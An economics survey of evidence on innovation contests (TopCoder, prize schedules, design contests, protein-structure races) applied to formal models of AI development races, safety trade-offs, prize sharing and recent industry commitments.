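The effect of extra rivals is harder to test in the field, because a contest that attracts many entrants probably differs from smaller ones in other ways too. TopCoder's online programming contests avoid much of this difficulty. The company divides several hundred entrants into virtual rooms of at most 20. Everyone has 75 minutes to solve the same three problems, but coders compete mainly against the others in their room. Rooms vary in size because entrants do not arrive in multiples of 20 and some fail to turn up.

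*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) compares rooms of competitors working on the same problem, using 9,661 observations that cover 645 problems set between 2001 and 2007. The table gives the paper's estimates of how one more competitor changes the scores in a room, after adjusting for skill.

| Type of problem | Average score | Best score |
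|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| One field of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several fields of knowledge | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Adding five competitors lowered the average score, which was about 283 points, by roughly 8 per cent. The fall in the best score was too small to distinguish from zero. Problems from a single field, such as geometry, usually have a standard method, but problems that combine fields often don't. Without a standard method, an extra coder also raises the chance that somebody finds a good approach.

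The difference between the two types of problem is statistically significant, but the 2.2-point gain on the harder type is much less certain. The published standard errors imply a margin of error of roughly four points either way. A large gain was unlikely because 99 per cent of the rooms had between 15 and 20 competitors, and going from 15 to 20 draws from a bell curve raises the expected best draw by only 0.13 standard deviations. The study is therefore a poor guide to the effect of expanding a race from two laboratories to five.

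Coders of different ability may also react differently to added rivals. The 2015 study tests a model by Moldovanu and Sela in which contestants know their own ability but not their rivals'. In the model, another rival has little effect on how hard a weak contestant works, because that contestant will probably lose anyway. A contestant of middling ability gains another close competitor and works less. The strongest, who would otherwise win comfortably, works a little harder to stay ahead.

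Boudreau and colleagues tested a tournament model using data on 2,775 coders, whom TopCoder assigned at random to 755 rooms with cash prizes between 2005 and 2007. When the number of competitors rose from 17 to 19, scores barely changed among the weakest coders, fell in the middle and rose at the top, as the model predicts. But over 95 per cent of the observations come from skill levels below the point where the effect turns positive, so the evidence that added competition encourages the best coders comes from very few people.

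The two studies use the same website and overlapping years, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. Neither measures effort directly. Prize winners in the 2015 sample received only $110 on average, and many coders also cared about their public ratings, which employers such as Google and Microsoft use to find talent. The rewards were therefore less concentrated among the top finishers than the cash prizes were.

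### Prize schedules and risk

Andersson and colleagues tested their contest on 237 people in Copenhagen, in groups of three. To explain the choice between effort and spread, they asked subjects to imagine firing an old cannon. Effort moves the cannon forward, so every shot lands further away. Spread lengthens the barrel, which makes both very long and very short shots more likely. Each group played five rounds under each of four prize schedules, and the prizes in each schedule totalled 360 Danish crowns.

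| Prizes for first, second and third | Effort: predicted / observed | Spread: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 30 / 17.5 | 10 / 5.5 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 18 / 17.3 | 0 / 4.8 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 18 / 17.1 | 0 / 3.8 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 6 / 13.8 | 0 / 3.9 |

As predicted, subjects bought the most spread under winner-take-all. The difference from each of the other schedules is statistically significant, but it is at most 1.7 units, compared with the 10 the model predicts. Effort was lower under the flattest schedule, but winner-take-all produced no more effort than the other two schedules.

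Weak incentives may explain part of the gap. If neither rival adds any spread, a player who adds 10 units under winner-take-all gains about 10 crowns in expected prize money and pays 5. Mistakes probably explain some of the rest. Spread cannot go below zero, so where the predicted amount is zero, confused subjects can only err by buying too much. Under every schedule except winner-take-all, spread fell with practice, and subjects who did better on a reasoning test bought less of it. This suggests that much of the spread under those schedules was a mistake that people could learn to avoid.

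The subjects who worked hardest also tended to buy the most spread, with a correlation of 0.29. This doesn't contradict Hvide's prediction that risk and low effort go together, because that prediction is about how one person's effort changes with risk. Andersson and colleagues describe a closer test, a 2010 experiment by Nieken in which pairs of subjects first chose high or low spread and then chose their effort. Those who chose high spread worked less, as Hvide predicted, but about half of all subjects were still choosing low spread after 27 rounds.

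Nieken's subjects also seemed to adjust their effort to their own spread but not to their rival's spread. This removes most of the reason for two equal contestants to widen their spread, because they would do so to make the rival ease off.

People may also take risks for reasons other than strategy. Andersson and colleagues cite an experiment by Eriksen and Kvaløy in which taking any risk was a mistake. Subjects still took a lot of risk, and they took more when they had more rivals or had just learned what the previous winner did. Finding that people take more risk when they have more rivals is therefore not enough to confirm the one-half rule.

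Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, tested prize structures in a real innovation contest that they ran with the biotechnology company Thermo Fisher. 184 people signed up, about half of them in teams. Participants had 54 hours to develop software that would help small clinics and laboratories in Mexico access good medical equipment. Graff Zivin and Lyons randomly assigned them to compete either for a single prize of $15,000 or for ten prizes ranging from $6,000 to $600 and totaling the same amount.

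A third of entrants submitted something under the single prize, compared with 30 per cent under the ten prizes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Six industry experts judged the entries. Those under the single prize ranked almost 25 per cent higher on novelty, which is statistically significant, and somewhat higher on overall quality, which is not. Most participants, including the person who won the $15,000, said they would prefer several prizes.

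These results rest on only 42 submissions. The single prize did significantly better on only one of the five judging criteria, novelty, although that was also the only one for which Graff Zivin and Lyons had a clear hypothesis in advance. Novelty is also not the same as risk. To support the theory, a study would need to show that results under the single prize were more spread out, with more bad entries as well as more good ones.

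### Originality in a close contest

A designer with a promising logo can polish it or try something new. Daniel Gross (not the Gross who worked with Bergstrom) studied this choice in 122 online contests in *Creativity Under Fire* (2018). The average contest lasted just over eight days, offered about $250 to a single winner and attracted 33 designers and 96 designs. Sponsors rated designs from one to five stars while the contest was still open. Designers could see how many designs had each rating, but not which of their rivals' designs had done well.

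In Gross's model, unlike the examples of symmetric risk, a new design is better on average than a tweaked old one, though it usually turns out worse. Suppose a new design is four times as good as the designer's first with probability 0.4, and only a quarter as good otherwise, while a tweaked version of the first is exactly as good as the original. The designer's chance of winning is the total quality of their two designs divided by the total quality of everyone's designs.

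| Rivals' total quality (first design = 1) | Designer stops | Designer tweaks | Designer tries something new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 80% | 79% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 52% |
| 20 | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

A designer who is well ahead gains most by tweaking an existing design, while one facing stronger rivals gains more by trying something new. Against very strong rivals, even a new design raises the chance of winning by less than two percentage points. With a $250 prize, that increase is worth about $4, so the designer will probably stop.

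Gross measured originality with software that scores the similarity of two images from 0 to 1. Designers who had just earned their first five-star rating usually followed it with a near copy. Their similarity scores rose by about 0.9 compared with those of designers with low ratings. If a rival also had five stars, the rise was only about half as large. Towards the end of a contest, five-star designers were most likely to keep competing with an original design when exactly one rival had five stars. They did so 52 per cent of the time. With three or more such rivals, their chance of giving up approached 70 per cent.

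Sponsors gave ratings at unpredictable times, so Gross could compare designers who knew about a five-star rival with designers who did not yet know, even though the ratings were not assigned at random. Ratings that designers had not yet seen had no apparent effect on their choices, which makes it less likely that something other than knowledge of the ratings explains the pattern.

He also paid professional designers to judge the 316 five-star designs on a finer scale. They rated original designs about half a standard deviation higher than tweaks, and disagreed more about them. But disagreement among judges is only indirect evidence of risk, and a logo is a much simpler product than a battery.

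Laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results on how competition affects creativity. Gross cites one by Erat and Gneezy, in which people made less creative puzzles when competing than when they had no incentive, and another by Bradler and colleagues, in which tournaments increased the number of unusual uses people thought of for everyday objects. In the second, it is unclear whether people became more original or just gave more answers. Gross suggests that the findings may differ partly because these experiments tested competition only as present or absent, whereas in the logo contests its effect depended on how strong it was.

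### Whether rivals choose different approaches

Gross's main results concern how far designers move away from their own earlier work, but the prediction about research paths is that competitors will move away from their rivals' work. He briefly examined this by comparing each designer's first entry with the designs already in the contest. First entries were slightly less similar to the highest-rated rival designs when those designs had high ratings, but he found no such pattern in comparisons with all earlier designs. The first result may well be chance, since designers could not see which rival designs had high ratings.

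Designs by different people were generally not very alike. The 90th percentile of similarity to a top-rated rival's design was only about 0.27, compared with about 0.75 for similarity to the designer's own earlier work. But the website bans copying, so this doesn't show that designers avoided resembling rivals' work to improve their odds.

The TopCoder contests provide similarly suggestive evidence, with a similar weakness. In one problem, coders had to calculate the probability that a basketball team would score, using a combination of geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 66 submitted a solution, and 47 of those solutions worked. Boudreau and colleagues quote a participant who found it strange that "almost everybody solved it differently". Coders could not read each other's programs until the writing phase ended, so it is very unlikely that they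 were avoiding their rivals' methods. They more likely chose different methods because none was obviously right.

Unusual approaches sometimes win. Jeppesen and Lakhani, cited by Boudreau and colleagues, studied InnoCentive, a website where companies post research problems. Solvers there were more likely to succeed when the problem was further from their own field. This suggests that outsiders bring useful methods, but not that they choose those methods because others have neglected them.

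The most relevant laboratory evidence comes from Nieken and Sliwka, who varied the correlation between two contestants' risky options. Andersson and colleagues report that the correlation affected how much risk the contestants chose. People can therefore respond to correlation when an experimenter builds it into a simple game. However, the contestants chose between safe and risky options, so the experiment did not test how people choose between a crowded path and an empty one.

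A direct test would need a record of each laboratory's approach and of what it knew about its rivals' approaches. It would also need an event that moved a rival onto a path for reasons unrelated to how promising the path was. Otherwise, laboratories may have chosen the same path or different ones simply because they agreed or disagreed about the evidence. None of these studies meets all these conditions.

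### Leaders and laggards

The evidence that people who are behind take more risk is broader. Gross cites a 1996 study by Brown, Harlow and Starks, which found that investment managers whose funds trailed their peers at mid-year made those funds more volatile afterwards. In an experiment by Vandegrift and Brown, which Andersson and colleagues describe, subjects who had lost the early rounds were especially likely to switch to a high-variance strategy.

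Contestants who are far behind may not take more risk. Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied weightlifters, who must announce the weight they will attempt. According to Gross, lifters who were moderately behind took more risk, but those far behind took less. This conflicts with models such as Anderson and Cabral's, in which a patient firm gambles once it is far enough behind. Gross doubts that the announced weights measure only risk, because announcing a heavy weight also commits the lifter to a certain effort. Lifters far behind might also be defending a lower place, which has no value in a winner-take-all model.

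Behaviour in the logo contests was closer to Liu's model, in which a laggard gambles for a while and then quits. Clear favourites mostly tweaked their designs. Original work was most common when a designer had about an even chance of winning. Designers with almost no chance gave up about 80 per cent of the time.

Leaders may also work less as their advantage grows. Casas-Arce and Martínez-Jerez found this in a contest with several rounds, according to the 2015 study by Boudreau and colleagues. Their finding matches the leader's part of the earlier prediction that a head start reduces effort on both sides.

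Evidence from industrial research is harder to obtain. The mainframe computer industry, studied in Khanna and Iansiti's *Firm Asymmetries and Sequential R&D* (1997), is a promising setting because the same few firms competed over successive generations of machines. But researchers cannot tell from a firm's spending and products which projects it considered and rejected. To test Cabral's prediction that the leader will try to take the same path as the laggard, they would need to know what each firm expected the other to do.

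### Speed and quality

A scientist racing for priority has to decide when the work is good enough to publish. In Hill and Stein's model, more time improves the work but increases the risk that somebody else will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so scientists rush them the most, and the most important results have the lowest quality.

A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a project that has taken *t* years reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−*t*) of its best possible quality, and the first team to publish gets credit in proportion to quality while the second gets nothing. If the chance of being beaten is 10 per cent a year, a team does best to publish after 2.4 years, at 91 per cent of the best possible quality. If competition raises the rate to 50 per cent a year, it does best to publish after 1.1 years, at 67 per cent.

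Hill and Stein tested their model with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. The archive is unusually suitable because it includes objective measures of each structure's quality. Structures with more scientific potential did attract more competition, and scientists finished them faster but at lower quality.

To check whether promising structures are just harder to work out, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs make them care less about publication and priority. Among these scientists, a structure's potential was less strongly linked to how quickly and how well they worked it out, which suggests that racing explains at least part of the link. But the comparison is not an experiment, and the two groups may also differ in their equipment or methods. Hill and Stein estimate that the costs associated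 with improving the low-quality structures total $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive began in 1971.

How much scientists should rush also depends on what happens to the team that comes second. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) used the same archive to identify teams that had raced to solve the same structure. The winners received more attention, but the losers still received some credit. Losing a race made a team only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish its work.

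Credit for second place can greatly weaken the incentive to rush. Suppose that in the example with a 50 per cent rate, a team that loses the race still finishes as planned and gets half the credit it would have received for winning. The best time to publish is then 2.2 years instead of 1.1, and quality rises from 67 to 89 per cent. Models that treat scientific priority as winner-take-all therefore probably overstate the pressure to rush, provided that scientists know how much credit the second team receives.

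### How the predictions have fared

The support for these predictions is uneven, and it is weakest for the choice of research path.

| Prediction | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| More rivals reduce average effort | Supported in fields of 15 to 20, though the strongest contestants may work harder |
| More rivals improve the best result when no standard method exists | Mixed: they do less harm than on routine problems, but a net gain is uncertain |
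| Top-heavy prizes encourage risk | Supported in direction, but the effect in the laboratory is much smaller than predicted |
| Top-heavy prizes change average effort | Mixed: flat prizes reduced it in one experiment, but the other comparisons found little difference |
| Contestants who are behind take more risk | Supported for those moderately behind, mixed for those far behind |
| Racing lowers quality | Supported in structural biology |
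| Rivals take different paths to avoid sharing success | Untested outside the laboratory, with only indirect evidence from experiments on correlated risks |
| Leaders try to take the same path as laggards | Untested in research |

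## How the prize for being first affects the speed of AI development

Tournament theory applies to AI developers only if the first laboratory to reach a milestone earns much more than the second. If each laboratory's income depends mainly on how good its own product is, AI development is closer to piece-rate work.

### How much being first is worth

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that nations should not race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they first set out the case that the prize for winning would be enormous. AGI means AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. It could take over most work, including AI research, so each advance might speed up the next and a small lead might grow quickly. A bigger economy and better technology would bring military superiority. At the extreme, whoever controlled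 the first AGI could dominate everyone else (a "decisive strategic advantage"), and coming second would have no value or even negative value.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that arriving first would be enough to gain a decisive advantage. AI at capability level 30 might give its owner such an advantage over a rival at level 15, but not over one only slightly behind. A large lead may also be hard to build. If extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, a follower can catch up with fewer resources than the leader needs to move ahead, and it can also train its own models on the leader's outputs. A well-funded state could probably steal the leader's model, and a rival that feared domination might sabotage the leader's data centres. These arguments are weakest if AI soon speeds up AI research, because better algorithms could then offset the diminishing returns. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum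 leave that question open.

Their case against racing depends heavily on the size of the prize. They describe the usual view with a two-nation game in which a nation gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Because racing is dangerous, they lower the payoff when both race to 1. Racing is still the best response, since it earns 4 instead of 3 against a rival that holds back and 1 instead of 0 against a rival that races. A smaller prize could change this. If a nation that held back could catch up later, holding back against a racer might be worth 2, which would make it the better response. If racing alone were also worth less than 3, neither nation would want to race.

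The commercial prize may be smaller than the strategic one. The Harvard economist Jason Furman told Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, that the race has no finish line. He compared better models to faster cars. A top speed of 500 miles an hour matters to a racing driver, but not to someone who never needs more than 100. The very best model matters for cybersecurity, espionage and some cutting-edge research, but most customers can increasingly manage with a much weaker one.

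Furman also observed that AI companies' valuations and spending look like bets on a winner-takes-most market, like Google's in search or Meta's in social networking. But people had to join Facebook because their friends were there, whereas one person can use ChatGPT and another Claude, and switching is fairly easy. The gap between first and second place may therefore be narrower than investors expect. Laboratories and governments still act on the prize they expect, so a mistaken belief in a huge prize could start a race as easily as a real prize would.

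Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it, and asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and why it would outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. Neither side has measured the prize for being first, so a model of an AI race has to assume its size.

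### Competing for the top of a benchmark

Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI models, offer a smaller but more clearly rank-based prize. The top model attracts a disproportionate share of attention, usage and contracts. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) models two identical laboratories competing for this position. The model is Lazear and Rosen's tournament, so with normal noise of standard deviation 1 and an effort cost of *e*²/2, each laboratory's effort is 0.282 times the prize gap.

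Haupt and colleagues also count the benefit to users, who get only the winner's model. Suppose each unit of effort improves that model by an amount worth 1 to society, and the noise is only measurement error. A prize gap of about 1.8 leads each laboratory to choose an effort of 0.5. Society gains 0.5, and the laboratories spend 0.25 in total. Doubling the gap doubles each laboratory's effort to 1, but their total spending rises to 1, which equals the whole benefit. Past a certain point, a bigger prize for first place speeds up progress without making society better off.

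A benchmark designer who cannot shrink the prize can still weaken the competition by choosing different questions. Designers normally prefer questions that measure ability reliably. But when the prize gap is wider than is best for society, the formula that Haupt and colleagues derive gives extra weight to questions with noisy scores, because noise lowers effort.

### Trading safety for speed

Most formal models of AI races are about danger as well as effort. The starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

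In a two-laboratory example, laboratory A is 0.3 units of progress ahead of laboratory B. Either can give up *s* units of progress for precautions, which give its AI a probability *s* of being safe if it wins. When losing is as bad as a catastrophe, B will abandon nearly all its precautions if that lets it win. A can therefore give up only 0.3 units without falling behind, so the chance of catastrophe is 70 per cent. If the laboratories were level, neither could take any precautions without falling behind.

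Catastrophe is less likely if losing the race is less bad. Suppose each laboratory values a rival's safe AI half as much as its own. A can now raise its safety level to 0.6. B could still win by cutting its level to just under 0.3, but a 30 per cent chance of its own safe AI is worth no more to B than a 60 per cent chance of A's. The chance of catastrophe falls to 40 per cent, even though the laboratories' abilities are the same.

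Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. In the example, if a laboratory knows exactly how far behind it is, it also knows which precautions it would have to drop to win.

### A month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI laboratories and compares what happens when they race with what happens when they follow a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", from when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory sets its speed by choosing what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The laboratories do not choose between technical approaches.

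A larger research share brings arrival forward, but less than proportionally. Computing power doubles every six months, so a laboratory that waits will have far more of it. Cutting the research share from 50 to 25 per cent delays arrival by only about four months.

A catastrophe at any laboratory would destroy the value of all three. Gan measures the danger by the cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk over the whole period:

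probability of catastrophe = 1 − exp(−cumulative hazard)

Delay lowers this hazard because each extra month of safety research makes all later models about 8 per cent less dangerous, but it also raises the hazard because the laboratories spend longer with models that are already dangerous. The first effect is larger in Gan's baseline, so delay reduces the risk overall.

The prize goes to one laboratory by the logit formula, with arrival dates in place of effort:

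A's chance of the prize = exp(−κ*T*₁) / (exp(−κ*T*₁) + exp(−κ*T*₂) + exp(−κ*T*₃))

Here *T*₁ is A's arrival date in months, *T*₂ and *T*₃ are its rivals' dates, and κ is the contest sensitivity. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. A laboratory that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive together wins the prize 55 per cent of the time. Arriving first therefore helps a lot but does not guarantee the prize, as one would expect if some customers later switch to a better model.

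The prize makes up half of the industry's total value, and the three laboratories share the other half equally whoever wins. Suppose they are level and one considers taking a month longer. Its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33.3 to 31.7 per cent, lowering its expected value by about 2.5 per cent. Its income would also arrive later, lowering that value by another 0.25 per cent, for a total loss of about 2.75 per cent.

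In return, catastrophe becomes less likely. But a laboratory that slows down alone achieves only a third of the reduction in hazard that all three would achieve by slowing down together. It will accept the delay only if a month's delay by everyone would lower the cumulative hazard by at least three times 2.75 per cent, or about 0.083. Gan calls this the hurdle, and it has three parts:

hurdle = *r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + κ(*N* − 1)π

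where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *N* is the number of laboratories and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first part, 0.25 per cent, is the cost of waiting for income. The second, 0.5 per cent, arises because rivals benefit from the lower risk without paying for the delay, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The third, 7.5 per cent, comes from the contest for the prize.

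A rule shared by all three laboratories removes the last two parts, because if they slow down together, none loses ground to the others and all of them reduce the hazard. They should then accept any month of delay that lowers the cumulative hazard by more than 0.25 per cent. The table gives the results.

| | Share of computing power for research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
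|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but the prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 69 months should not be read as an estimate of the best pace. Computing power would grow almost 3,000-fold in that time, which is why such a tiny research share is eventually enough. Gan also leaves out the revenue that laboratories would earn from better models during the period and the benefits to their customers, and so understates the losses from delay.

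### How much the contest explains

Gan assumes how fast laboratories race rather than estimating it. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on research. At that speed, another month's delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 8.3 per cent. Discounting and the hazard externality explain why a laboratory would refuse a month's delay that lowered the hazard by less than 0.75 per cent, but not one that lowered it by 8.3 per cent. Gan sets the contest sensitivity to account for the rest. The contest therefore makes up a large part of the hurdle mostly because of the assumed speed.

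For the same reason, Gan's fit is weak evidence about how rank-based the reward is. A prize half as large would fit equally well if the contest were twice as sensitive to arrival dates. Even an exact measurement of how fast real laboratories go would not settle this, because speed depends on the sensitivity multiplied by the prize's share of the industry's value.

The share of the risk attributed to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap to the 6 per cent reached under the common rule. If each laboratory first counts the full hazard of its own research, the probability falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. The order matters because the contest and the laboratories' neglect of part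 of the hazard each strengthen the other's effect. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for the same improvement in its odds of winning.

The contest accounts for less when the overall danger is lower. When Gan sets the probability of catastrophe under racing at 25 per cent, the first of the two figures falls from 91 to 69 per cent and the second from 39 to 20 per cent. If the probability is below about 12 per cent, discounting and the hazard externality alone push laboratories past the assumed speed, even without a prize for being first.

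The model is more useful for estimating how much the prize for being first would affect speed and risk if its other assumptions were right. Halving the contest sensitivity, which might be appropriate if customers switch as easily as Furman thinks, lowers the research share to 8 per cent, lengthens the time to finish to 29 months and reduces the probability of catastrophe to 49 per cent. Doubling it makes the laboratories put everything except the 5 per cent for safety into research, and they finish in under 15 months with an 81 per cent probability of catastrophe.

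In Gan's baseline, each laboratory also goes faster when there are more of them. With two laboratories, each spends 11 per cent of its computing power on research. With three, each spends 50 per cent, and with four, each spends all it can. In the ratio contest, each participant spends less as rivals join. An extra laboratory in Gan's model gives each of the others one more rival to win the prize from, and leaves each responsible for a smaller share of the total hazard. If every laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, the contest's part of the hurdle is highest with three laboratories and falls with more, although the total risk keeps rising in the cases Gan calculated.

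In Gan's model, each additional laboratory brings its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among laboratories. According to Gan, the paper finds that splitting the industry into more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

### Whether a shared danger restrains a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that the risk of a catastrophe, however severe, would not make everyone slow down, because the loser of the race would suffer the catastrophe too.

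Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the laboratory that deploys it first and nothing to the other, and has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each loses 1,000. On average, deploying first is worth 80 − 200, or −120, while letting the rival deploy first is worth −200. Going first is better by 80, and would still be if each laboratory stood to lose 10,000, because the loss is the same whoever deploys. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which laboratories deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

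The argument assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. If both laboratories held back, each would get 0, which is far better than −120. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players can choose to cooperate before a race begins. Cooperation is stable in that model if the harm from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan's model starts with the race already under way and assumes that the rival will accelerate. The main difference is whether one laboratory's restraint can change what the other does.

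*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a steady rate. Catastrophe is possible only while the more advanced firm is above this threshold. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means staying level with the threshold.

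Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by 30 per cent and lowers its rival's by 20 per cent. The threshold rises at half of full speed, and being above it brings a constant yearly hazard. Each firm's profits grow by about 10 per cent a year if both firms race and by about 5 per cent if both pace. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the following outcomes for different hazards.

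| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing |
| 5% to 15% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 15% a year | Pacing |

If the risk is below 5 per cent, the extra growth is worth it even if the firms could agree on a speed. Above 15 per cent, a leading firm would rather slow down for a while than run the risk, even against a rival that never slows. In the middle range, both firms would be better off slowing down, but each will race if it expects the other always to race. The reward depends on relative position to the extent that one firm's progress harms the other's profits, and the middle range widens as this harm increases. If progress did no harm to rivals, the two limits would coincide.

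A greater danger can therefore lead the firms in this model to hold back, but only if each can see whether the other has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new models hidden for a fixed time before deploying them. In the example, if the hazard is 6 per cent a year, pacing can last only if this delay is no more than about a year. At 10 per cent, the delay can be almost six years. Information about rivals helps here, although it increased the danger in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Teams in that model decide only once, so they can use the information to cut precautions but not to punish a rival for speeding up.

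### Sharing the prize among developers

Tan's first remedy is for the winner to share the prize, for instance through a windfall clause, which is an advance promise to give away part of any enormous profit. If the two laboratories in the example split the 100 equally, each gets 40 − 200, or −160, whichever one deploys, so neither gains by going first.

Gan's model can be used to estimate roughly what sharing part of the prize might achieve. If the three laboratories agreed to divide half of the prize equally and compete for the other half, the contest's part of the hurdle would halve. Halving the contest sensitivity has the same effect, so the result would again be 29 months and a 49 per cent probability of catastrophe. Dividing the whole prize equally would give the no-contest result of 55 months and 12 per cent. The laboratories would have to agree early, because one that was confident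 of winning would have little reason to sign. The agreement would cover only money, not military power or the prestige of being first.

Tan's other remedy is liability, which makes deployment costlier instead of making victory less valuable. The liability for a catastrophe would have to reach the combined loss of both players to close the suicide region. Nobody could collect it after a catastrophe that ended civilization. Tan replies that lesser disasters would come from the same failures, and that a laboratory cannot tell in advance which kind it is risking, so the threat of liability would still discourage unsafe deployment. But even a lesser disaster might cost far more than a company with limited liability could pay.

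Open publication would go further than either remedy in Gan's model. If every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, and each laboratory's research would speed up all the others. Each would then take into account the whole hazard it created and choose the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, companies publish late, keep some findings private and cannot stop foreign rivals from using what they do publish.

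### People and language models in a simulated race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven language models played a simplified AI race with how people played it in an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han. In each round, two companies choose between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5 and earns slightly more. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The company in front at the end wins 100 points, or the two split them if they are level. But the winner may then lose everything, with a maximum probability of 10, 60 or 90 per cent that is multiplied by the fraction of its choices that were unsafe.

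The prize makes a tiny lead very valuable. In a nine-round race, two companies that always choose safe development get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, it wins outright, and its expected score is about 99 points even at the highest risk level. If both always choose unsafe development at that level, each has an expected score of only about 7.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
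|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Pham and colleagues sorted the players' sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. The humans used all eleven, but 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three cautious ones. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but about half of its games fitted none of the patterns, so a similar average is poor evidence that a language model plays as people do.

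The human results also differ from those of a theoretical model in which more successful strategies spread through a population. The model predicts that unsafe choices fall from 98 to 2 per cent as the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 per cent, but Domingos and Han found no clear difference between the two risk levels. People's choices depended more on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This agrees with other evidence that contestants who are moderately behind take more risk.

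Among the language models, the effect of position depended on the instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20 per cent of the time when in front and 33 per cent when last. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as keen on risk, the pattern reversed, with unsafe choices 63 per cent of the time when in front and 50 per cent when last. It is also unclear how well such models understand the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model tested separately, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time.

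The game has little bearing on a shared catastrophe, because only the winner can suffer the setback and the loser keeps its points. Tan assumes the opposite, that a rival's recklessness can also harm a player who has fallen behind.

### The accord and the training delay

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord would therefore not slow the race, because a laboratory would still gain as much from finishing earlier.

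The accord could still reduce the danger by increasing safety work. Gan calculates that if every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to 4 per cent. In the model, part of the benefit of the extra safety work is lost because laboratories put the remaining 75 per cent of their computing power into research. The model probably exaggerates this response, since no company that needs revenue would leave itself without computing power to serve customers.

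Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that audits would also make pacing easier to sustain if they showed rivals what each laboratory had developed internally. However, the accord does not require companies to publish the audit findings.

In the second event, Anthropic postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei (November 2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that smaller-scale research would continue. The AI Futures Project (December 2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

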